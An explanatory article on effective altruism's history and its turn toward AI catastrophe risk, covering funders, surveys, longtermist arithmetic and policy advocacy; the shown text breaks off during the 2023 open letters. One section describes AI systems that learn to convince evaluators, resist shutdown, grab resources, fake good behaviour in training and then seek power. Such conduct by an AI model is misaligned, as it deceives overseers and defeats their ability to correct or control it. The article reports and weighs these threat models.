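# Effective altruism and warnings of AI catastrophe: how the advocacy arose and whether it is manipulative

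## Effective altruism, existential risk and the dispute over AI warnings

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. It took shape in the late 2000s among moral philosophers and people who compared charities, and its early work mostly concerned global poverty. Since then, many of its members and the largest funders close to it have come to treat the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy or disempower humanity as a top priority. They pay for research on that risk, and some of them warn the public and governments about it in stark terms. Critics call these warnings manipulative, while defenders say people have a right to hear about a danger of this size.

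### Effective altruism and its founders

The movement's ideas are older than its name. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a person who would ruin a good suit to save a drowning child should, for the same reason, give up luxuries to save children dying of poverty far away. *History of effective altruism*, on the movement's own EA Forum, lists this argument among the movement's main influences. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell to evaluate charities full time, after they and colleagues from the finance industry had looked for good charities and found little data. Two years later the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Ord had calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so a professor who kept living like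 a student could pay for about 42,000 cures over a lifetime. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

The pledge group and the careers project then needed a parent charity. In December 2011, seventeen people voted on its name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". They did not intend the charity to be public-facing, but "effective altruism" became the name of the whole movement. In the same year, GiveWell began working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That partnership became Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and is the largest funder linked to EA.

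Effective altruism has no official definition. The most careful attempt at one, MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), divides it into an intellectual project and a practical one. The intellectual project is to work out, by evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with given resources, where "good" provisionally means wellbeing and everyone's wellbeing counts equally. The practical project is to act on the answers. MacAskill left out any duty to give, partly because in a 2015 survey 80 per cent of the movement's leaders had opposed including one. The definition does not name a cause either, so someone who accepts it need not believe that an AI catastrophe is coming. They might spend money on mosquito nets, campaigns against cages for hens or AI research, depending on where the evidence seems to lead.

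### The members and their causes

The movement is small. The researcher David Moss estimated in 2019 that it had between 4,700 and 10,000 members, about 2,300 of them highly engaged. Most of what outsiders know about its members comes from a survey that the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that 68.8 per cent of respondents to the 2024 survey were men, 75 per cent were white and 70 per cent leaned left, and that their average age was 32.4. Because the survey is voluntary, nobody knows the movement's true makeup. People at its edges are probably the least likely to respond.

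Respondents were split over which causes to prioritize. About 70 per cent rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about the same share rated global health and poverty that highly, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. When respondents hypothetically divided the movement's resources, they gave on average 36.6 per cent to present-day human causes, 35 per cent to causes concerned with the long-run future and 24.3 per cent to animals. The most engaged members gave 38.9 per cent to the long-run future and 29.6 per cent to people alive now. Respondents who thought the movement should defer to mainstream experts tended to rate AI risks lower. This correlation fits the critics' picture of a group with unusual confidence in its own reasoning, but it cannot show whether that confidence is misplaced.

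Much of the movement's work therefore has nothing to do with AI. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026), a member's defence of the movement, cites GiveWell's estimate that its giving has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries. Olvera also lists campaigns to remove lead from paint and to get more housing built.

### Longtermism, rationalists and AI safety

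Public argument often treats effective altruism as one thing with three neighbours that overlap with it.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's page *Longtermism* bases this view on the claims that future people matter morally, that there could be very many of them, and that actions taken now can affect how good their future is. MacAskill also describes a stronger version, in which improving the long-run future is *the* key priority. In either version, human extinction would be an especially great loss because it would prevent all later lives. Effective altruists disagree about longtermism, but worry about AI does not depend on it, because someone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades can fear for people who are already alive.

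The rationalist community grew up in the 2000s around the blog Overcoming Bias and then the website LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky was the central writer. Its members share an interest in clear thinking and in how human reasoning goes wrong. They were already discussing the risk of human extinction from AI when effective altruists took up the subject. The two communities have always had many members in common, but people can belong to one without adopting the other's practices, such as giving to charity or reading LessWrong.

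AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, which in this debate mainly means catastrophic harm. EA money and people helped build the field, and Nolan and Forlini note that many effective altruists have gone to work at the leading AI companies. But the field now has its own training programmes, and Olvera thinks it is becoming a separate movement, since many newcomers join because they care about AI and have no attachment to EA. Their daily work includes computer security, chip export controls, and records of AI system failures.

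Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination by automated systems, object when others reserve the word "safety" for preventing extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) explain in *Views on AI aren't binary* that this usage implies that biased software in law enforcement is not a safety issue for the people it affects. The dispute intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who work on the social risks of AI criticised the letter for putting speculative dangers ahead of harms the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues consider the picture of two hostile camps a caricature, because the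 camps overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policies. However, they trace the dispute partly to the two sides' very different estimates of how likely AI is to become uncontrollable.

### The worry about advanced AI

The first step in the argument for that possibility is that AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including designing better AI.

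Goals come next. Programmers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train it, which means that they adjust it automatically, over and over, until its outputs score well on some measure. What the system ends up pursuing can differ from what they wanted, and specialists then call it misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, describes two ways in which this happens:

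- In goal misspecification, the measure is a poor stand-in for the aim. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, while the answers themselves got no better.
- In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

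A weak system with the wrong goal is a nuisance that its makers can correct. The argument concerns systems stronger than their makers. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources, so a capable system would tend to resist shutdown and acquire resources whatever its final goal, even without malice towards people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, traces a version of this reasoning in the arguments of 12 speakers. That version ends with an AI that competes with humanity and displaces it.

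Correction could also fail without anyone noticing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that developers have relied on human evaluators to spot bad behaviour and penalise it. That check weakens as systems become too capable for evaluators to recognise bad behaviour, and a misaligned system could fake good behaviour during training and seek power afterwards. The chain ends in loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly.

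People who reject the conclusion usually dispute a particular step in the argument. Some think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also stresses that the outcome depends on people deploying the system somewhere it can do great damage, a condition that short versions of the argument tend to leave out. For example, a system with access to cloud computers has many more opportunities to copy itself than a customer-service chatbot does.

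The experimental evidence is incomplete. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, often because the experiments were artificial. The term does not mean that the risk is improbable, and they decline to give a probability. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, and the systems they reviewed date from mid-2025 or earlier.

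### Existential risk and p(doom)

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. This includes a future in which people survive but can never recover or develop, but not a world war with conventional weapons, however terrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it. Ord later defined it more briefly as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

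Bostrom's paper appeared nine years before effective altruism had a name. Its list of such risks already included a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over people. In his example, someone tells the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom also argued that risk depends partly on what people can rule out at the time, a point that still causes confusion. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because people had to decide on the knowledge they had.

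P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and the figure is a best guess. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophical paper, defines P(doom) as the probability that AI will destroy humanity, which is narrower than existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Two people who both say "10 per cent" may have different events in mind, and often different periods of time.

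### What the dispute is about

Arguments about the warnings often mix three separate questions: whether the risk is real, whether the advocates are sincere, and whether their methods of persuasion are fair.

Whether the risk is real depends on machines and the institutions around them, so technical evidence is relevant but the character of the people raising the alarm is not. Sincerity concerns what those people believe, which an outsider has to judge from their conduct, their private statements and whether they sacrifice anything for their views. Fairness concerns how a message affects its audience. It depends on whether the speakers represent the evidence accurately, whether they are open about who pays them, and whether listeners can still judge the matter for themselves. Philosophers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation.

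A campaigner may be right about the danger and still mislead people about how certain it is, and a company may say something true for purely commercial reasons. Olvera, a member of the movement, writes that some of the most alarmed advocates do put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent or more, but that a larger number think the chance is smaller and project certainty to spur action. This is one member's impression from many conversations. If it is right, the larger group sincerely fears AI but is less than honest about how likely it thinks catastrophe is.

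Some critics of the warnings of AI catastrophe say that effective altruists and their funders manufacture fear of a speculative danger to win support for the regulation they want. Others say that talk of extinction serves AI companies by making their products seem immensely powerful, and that it hides the harms AI already causes. Defenders say the warnings legitimately inform the public about a serious risk.

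Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the US administration began attacking the effective altruism movement by name in September 2026, and that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". President Donald Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, which both denies the risk and accuses those who warn of it of dishonesty. His adviser David Sacks spoke instead of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a charge about how those people are organised and what motivates them, which could be true even if the danger were real.

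## How effective altruists came to put AI risk first

Two small institutes were working on the danger from advanced AI before effective altruism existed. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to hasten the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. He soon decided that such machines would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to give them goals that fit human values. The institute turned to that problem and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2005 Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Toby Ord and William MacAskill later started Giving What We Can. Bostrom supplemented Yudkowsky's worry about machines with an argument about how much humanity stands to lose.

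### The argument from future lives

Bostrom first made the argument in 2003, in an essay of about five pages called "Astronomical Waste". He restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) with a simple calculation, which assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. If a project lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, the expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

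Bostrom's less cautious estimate, which assumes that future minds run on computers and spread through space, is at least 10⁵² lives. He used these numbers to support a rule of thumb called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The reasoning assumes that the value of lives can be added together, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person exists yet. Anyone who sees no moral reason to bring happy people into existence can reject the argument by denying the last assumption.

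In the same year the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had helped launch the Centre for Effective Altruism, defended those assumptions in a doctoral thesis on the "overwhelming importance" of shaping the far future. He argued that present actions matter most, in expectation, for how they affect the path of civilisation over millions of years, including through changes well short of extinction.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of this ethics for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that humanity must survive ten million centuries in a row to reach Bostrom's billion years. If the risk of extinction is r per century, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − r) to the power of ten million. For this chance to reach even one in a hundred million, r must fall to about two in a million.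 Longtermists commonly put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. The seemingly tiny reduction in Bostrom's calculation therefore requires an enormous fall in risk, most of it in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

Humanity also still faces other dangers after averting one. If the risk stays at 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect about four more centuries, and the expected number of future lives drops from 10¹⁶ to four billion. The table gives Thorstad's figures for different levels of constant risk and multiplies each by a one-off cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk.

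| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future lives | Future lives gained by the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bostrom's sum) | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |
| 0.1 per cent | 10¹² | 10,000 |
| 1 per cent | 10¹¹ | 1,000 |
| 20 per cent | 4 × 10⁹ | 40 |

The result is awkward for people who stress how dangerous the world is, because preventing one catastrophe is worth less if the risk of others stays high. Thorstad applied the same corrections to a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. In the estimate's most favourable model, the cost of saving a year of life rose from at most $5 to at least $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. The future population may also be far smaller than Bostrom supposed. Thorstad cites a projection in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

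Defenders of the argument reply that it works even if a safe future is unlikely, as long as one is possible. The nautilus family, a group of shelled sea creatures, has lasted some 500 million years, so very low rates of extinction do occur in nature. A civilisation spread over many stars might be even harder to destroy. Someone who gives Bostrom's billion-year future a 1 per cent chance still expects 10¹⁴ lives, and the same small cut in risk is then worth a million lives. Thorstad uses the term "time of perils" hypothesis for the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone has good reason to believe it. The defenders' reply also changes the argument, because nearly all the value now comes from one uncertain outcome, which often depends on advanced AI ending most other dangers. People who doubt that such AI is possible have little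 reason to accept the argument in this form.

A simpler calculation avoids these objections by counting only people who are already alive. There are about eight billion of them, so reducing the risk of extinction in their lifetimes by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average.

### Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky, who later directed the largest sums to AI safety, began as a critic. He came across Yudkowsky's ideas in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he found them fascinating and accepted that a powerful AI need not share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the Singularity Institute, and he assumed the experts had good counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. The institute's staff also seemed to think they might build the first human-level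 AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, which did not increase his confidence in them.

He expressed these views early, in a post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010). He called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but he did not consider the institute a strong choice for donors.

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong. His central objection concerned the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores the possible routes and shows the user the best one, whereas an agent would choose a route and drive. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like a tool, and thought the institute was adding to the danger by planning for agents. He put the chance of disaster from switching on a supposedly friendly agent above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's most capable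 people had checked its design. He also had ordinary complaints about the institute as a charity, including the theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when the stakes were so high. He rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", in which an imagined payoff is so large that multiplying it by its probability seems to justify giving money, however improbable the claim. He noted that the institute's most prominent people also rejected the argument. In a later reply to them, he disagreed with Bostrom that reducing existential risk should dominate altruistic decisions. Still, he considered preventing human extinction a promising field for donors and planned to investigate it.

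Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded many of the organisational faults. A systems administrator who commented on the post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, replied to the tool argument from experience. The commenter routinely built programs that answered a question and, once the programs were reliable, let them act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same with their chatbots.

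### How he changed his mind

Between 2013 and 2015 Karnofsky gave up his explanation for the experts' silence. He moved to San Francisco, met people in machine learning, and heard that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the topic or afraid of looking unserious. These colleagues did not seem to have specific reasons for dismissing it. In January 2014 his team began a brief investigation of AI risk.

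Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out later that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, because it made much the same case as the Singularity Institute, only more carefully. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning the goals of AI with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 persuaded him that there were no hidden counterarguments. Meanwhile, progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

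He concluded that no academic field had real expertise in the risks of advanced AI, and that few people had thought about them longer than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He decided to treat a lack of expert endorsement as weaker evidence against an argument, and attention from effective altruists as stronger evidence for it.

This account comes from Karnofsky, who made the decision, but his posts from 2010 and 2012 confirm where he started. A sceptic could object that he discarded a useful safeguard, since an idea can lack expert support because it is poor and not only because nobody has examined it. Karnofsky concluded that nobody had examined this one, based on conversations and the weakness of the criticisms he read. That is reasonable evidence, but it depends heavily on his own judgement. He was also sharing a house with Beckstead at the time. He acknowledged that his social circle had influenced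 him but thought the effect was minor, which outsiders cannot check.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, chose its causes by three criteria. Importance is how much good would come of solving the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and effort already go into it, and tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. Effective altruists sometimes multiply the three to estimate the good done by an extra dollar:

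good per 1 per cent of the problem solved × percentage solved per 1 per cent increase in resources × percentage increase in resources per extra dollar

The last factor strongly favours neglected fields, because another million dollars increases a $10 million field's resources by 10 per cent but a $10 billion field's by only 0.01 per cent.

In 2016 Karnofsky applied the criteria to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He based its importance on the prospect of "transformative AI", which he defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave this at least a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. He expected the results to be mostly good, but saw two ways they could be catastrophic: people might misuse the technology, or a powerful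 system might pursue a badly specified goal. He did not think the second was very likely overall, but he considered the stakes high enough that even a modest probability mattered.

On neglectedness, he found that only a few organisations, most of them connected to effective altruism, were devoted to the risks, and that they employed few experienced AI researchers. Elon Musk, the main private donor, was turning his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory.

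His biggest reservation had been tractability, since transformative AI might also be more than a century away and early work on it might prove useless. He was reassured that researchers could already study some of the technical problems, such as a system that learns to tamper with the sensor that reports its reward. It also reassured him that a funder could help a new field grow, which takes decades in any case.

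This decision used expected values, but with probabilities of around a tenth rather than Bostrom's 10⁻⁸, so Thorstad's objections weaken it much less than they weaken the calculation with 10¹⁶ lives. Its weakness is that each input was a judgement based on little data, and Karnofsky himself wrote that much of the reasoning was highly debatable. The result also goes out of date quickly, because a cause stops being neglected once it attracts money and attention. Karnofsky had already wondered in 2015 whether the success of *Superintelligence* had used up the opportunity.

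Karnofsky also thought that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate portrayals in the media, and that these could lead to premature or harmful regulation. So the head of what became the movement's largest funder was worried about overstated warnings years before its critics made them a political issue.

### From one funder's bet to the movement's leading cause

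At first Open Philanthropy committed more senior staff time than money. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, also turned towards AI, and by 2016 was calling it the world's most pressing problem. Its article *The case for reducing existential risks* argues that civilisation's first priority should be to survive, because survivors can still solve their other problems. This advice mattered because it influenced careers as well as donations. A graduate who might once have taken a job in finance to give money away could now read that the best option was research on AI.

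The funder's staff also grew more worried. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that an accident was not very likely. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra argued that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead with the most straightforward training methods. Open Philanthropy included her argument among the writings it collected in 2024. It said that it had no institutional view and that its staff often disagreed.

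For a few months in 2022, a second fortune seemed likely to speed up the shift. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had taken MacAskill's advice to earn a lot and give it away. In February his foundation launched the Future Fund, with Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an adviser, and planned to give at least $100 million within the year to projects for the long-run future. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned within days, leaving the movement more dependent on Open Philanthropy again. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The scandal embarrassed people who had praised him, and critics asked whether a habit of weighing everything by its expected benefits had helped him excuse theft, but it had no bearing on whether AI was dangerous. Later in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT,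 which made the movement's most unusual concern a common topic of conversation.

Yearly surveys show that members' priorities changed more slowly and less completely than funders' decisions. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which compares results over time, found that global health and poverty led clearly in 2015. *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reported that poverty still came first in 2019, followed by research on how to choose causes and then AI. Support for most causes peaked around 2020. By 2024 climate change and mental health had fallen to their lowest ratings yet, and Ballan found that only AI risks and animal welfare had risen steadily since the survey first included them. Even then, about as many respondents gave a high rating to global health as to AI.

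In an earlier round of the *EA Survey*, 47 per cent of highly engaged respondents gave their top rating only to causes concerned with the long-run future, and 13 per cent only to nearer-term causes. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26 per cent and 31 per cent. Engagement may persuade people to prioritise the long-run future, or those who remain unpersuaded may drift away. The surveys cannot separate these explanations.

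"AI first" therefore describes the movement's career advisers and many of its most active members better than its membership as a whole. The career adviser 80,000 Hours went further in 2025 and announced that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of human-level AI go well. But researchers in the movement were also preparing for many new large donors in 2026, and planned to compare global health, animal welfare and long-term causes for them.

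### The charge of bait-and-switch

Some critics see this history as a deception. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the founders planned from the start to recruit people through appeals about malaria nets and then lead them to AI. She draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who found that the movement had one message for the public and another for a "core" that cared mainly about existential risk.

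Much of Weiss-Blatt's evidence comes from members' own forums. In 2011 an influential member of Giving What We Can recommended that the careers project talk about "lives saved" in public and tell committed members about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it drew people towards "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI safety charities, thought members should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. Jonas Vollmer, whose organisation raised money for poverty charities, said in 2018 that it prioritised the long-run future but found poverty "much easier" to raise funds for.

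Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, makes the related charge in *Selling "longtermism"* (2022) that the movement's name and MacAskill's popular book *What We Owe the Future* are marketing that hides a stranger set of beliefs. Torres notes that the book barely mentions vast future populations of digital people, although MacAskill had discussed them in an academic paper the year before. MacAskill said he had run out of space. Torres suspects that he feared putting readers off, but this is a guess.

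The claim that effective altruists planned from the start to put AI risk first does not fit the record. In 2012 the co-founder of GiveWell, one of the movement's founding organisations, argued publicly that donors should not support the Singularity Institute, then the leading AI risk charity. When Jeff Kaufman, an early member, listed the movement's groups that year in *A Name for a Movement?*, he included GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, but not the Singularity Institute. The movement's largest funder came to AI late and announced the change on its public blog. In 2017 the movement's own website carried *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), which explained the funder's work on the subject.

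A narrower version of the charge is better supported. Some influential people in the Oxford and LessWrong circles believed early on that existential risk mattered most, and some of them deliberately kept it out of introductions to the movement. MacAskill wrote in November 2012 that existential risk "dwarfed" global poverty for anyone who took the arguments seriously. He wrote this under his own name, but on LessWrong, where a newcomer who cared about malaria was unlikely to see it. The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who donated only to MIRI were writing introductions full of poverty examples. Such an introduction can mislead readers about what its author thinks they should do, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

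The name "effective altruism" is weak evidence for either side. MacAskill's *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* lists alternatives such as "High Impact Alliance" and "Big Visions Network", and he admits that the founders had begun to see the value of good marketing. But they were naming a legal entity that they expected the public would never notice. Torres has a stronger case about "longtermism". In 2019 MacAskill considered giving the word its stronger meaning, which he thought was probably the correct view. He chose the weaker one, partly because it appealed to policymakers and the wider public. He explained this openly on the EA Forum, but someone who read only the definition would not learn how far his own view went.

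Members' accounts of how they changed causes could reflect either good arguments or tricks by recruiters. In the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 42 per cent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty, and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-run future. A later survey asked how far particular causes, as opposed to general principles, had drawn people in. It found that 57.2 per cent of respondents thought they would probably have become involved anyway, while 31.5 per cent thought they probably would not. People who felt tricked and left are unlikely to have answered. At least one organiser who stayed, Sam Hilton, wrote in 2020 that his 80,000 Hours adviser had seemed to have a hidden agenda to push him into AI work.

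By 2019 a guide for members of the movement was warning that a newcomer drawn in by poverty work could feel cheated at an event about speculative research. It advised mentioning a wide range of causes from the start. Weiss-Blatt reads this advice as more management of appearances, but it is also the obvious way to avoid misleading newcomers. She shows that some recruiters were less than frank about their priorities, but she gives no case in which an organisation took money for malaria nets and spent it on AI.

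## How the warnings are made and spread

For about ten years, the donors who paid for warnings about AI aimed them mainly at laboratories, universities and governments. In 2023 two open letters brought the subject to a much larger audience through worldwide press coverage. Since 2025 advocates have also addressed the public directly with a book, a film and sponsored online videos.

Not all of these advocates belong to effective altruism. An organisation is EA-funded if it takes money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) or another funder close to the movement. It is EA-linked if its leaders come from the movement but its money comes from elsewhere, and independent if it has neither tie. Taking a grant does not mean that an organisation merely repeats its funder's views. The RAND Corporation, for example, is EA-funded, but it is a think tank that has advised the US government since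 the 1940s.

### Professors, fellows and Senate staff

The funders began by giving the subject academic standing, which meant that an official who wanted to hear about dangerous AI could call a professor at a leading university. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a late 2023 Politico article about the movement's arrival in Washington, reports that Open Philanthropy put $5.5 million into a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, led by Stuart Russell, and later added $11 million.

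The next step was to place people who knew the subject in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an EA-funded nonprofit, trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and places them for a year or two in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* described the programme in 2023, when Horizon was a year old. Open Philanthropy was its first funder. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such fellows' salaries, so an office can gain a technical expert at little cost. Many fellows then receive job offers from the government.

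The programme grew quickly. By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It was still recruiting in the summer of 2026, when Binghamton University told students in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* that they would join more than 100 other fellows and alumni.

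Several new think tanks also opened in Washington in 2023. Matsakis (2023) traced the money and people behind them in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, and found that some with no grant from Open Philanthropy still had founders from the movement. The table combines her findings with the Politico article's.

| Organisation | What it did in 2023 | Tie to effective altruism |
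|---|---|---|
| RAND Corporation | Helped draft President Biden's October order on AI | EA-funded: more than $15 million that year for AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Published research on risks from the most advanced AI | EA-funded, through Rethink Priorities |
| Center for AI Safety | Organised the extinction statement and registered its first federal lobbyist | EA-funded |
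| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Set out to become a major voice on AI policy | EA-linked: founder Eric Gastfriend paid for it himself and had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Published polls and met two dozen lawmakers | EA-linked: anonymous donors from technology and finance, and a founder, Daniel Colson, who had once been active in the movement |

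Politico found staff with Open Philanthropy funding in all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had chosen to look into AI. One biosecurity researcher called this "an epic infiltration". Another said that constant repetition was leading officials to assume the risk was real without asking whether it was. Both spoke anonymously because they feared losing money from funders close to the movement, which is a sign of how much the field depended on a few donors. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that a broad set of experts now recognised the risks, and that people had once dismissed his group's work on pandemics as speculative too.

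It is harder to show that the fellows changed any policy. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China, as do many people who care only about national security. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon said it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their opinions and lets hosts direct the fellows' work. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. Tim Stretton, who directs a congressional oversight project, nevertheless sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on rules that matter to their funders.

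Horizon's defence answers the charge that it sends out agents with instructions, but does not fully address the milder worry that a donor who pays for one kind of expertise affects which questions an office has the staff to ask. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Politico that the money for AI fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided", because technologists who disagreed had no similar organisations.

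Lawmakers weighed what they heard. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a Capitol Hill screening of a short film in which AI causes a nuclear war. FLI's Emilia Javorsky then urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open-source AI models, which anyone can download. Lieu made no promise, and later wondered why so few groups like FLI asked for rules on biased facial recognition. Schumer had heard experts disagree about catastrophe and concluded that "when it's that severe, we can't take the risk". Open Philanthropy had used the same reasoning about expected harm to choose the cause. This reasoning can persuade a listener who has not decided which experts are right.

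### The two open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the pause letter in March 2023, is partly within the effective altruism movement. Politico described its founders as leading figures in the movement, and its donors have included Open Philanthropy and a foundation financed by Elon Musk. FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Russell, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signers saw it only when FLI asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Within about a week, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. Someone shared the letter on social media before its release, and pranksters added false names until FLI improved its checks.

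Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attracted much of the attention. Hardly anyone asked the less famous experts what they thought they were endorsing, but two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023), did so for a course that spring. For *Why They're Worried*, they sent 143 emails to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signers from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

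Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and many did not share the letter's apocalyptic outlook. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. But they all believed that companies were moving too fast, and they wanted regulators, developers and the public to notice. Some hoped the letter would give a cautious company an excuse to slow down. Their own worries included misinformation, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few large firms.

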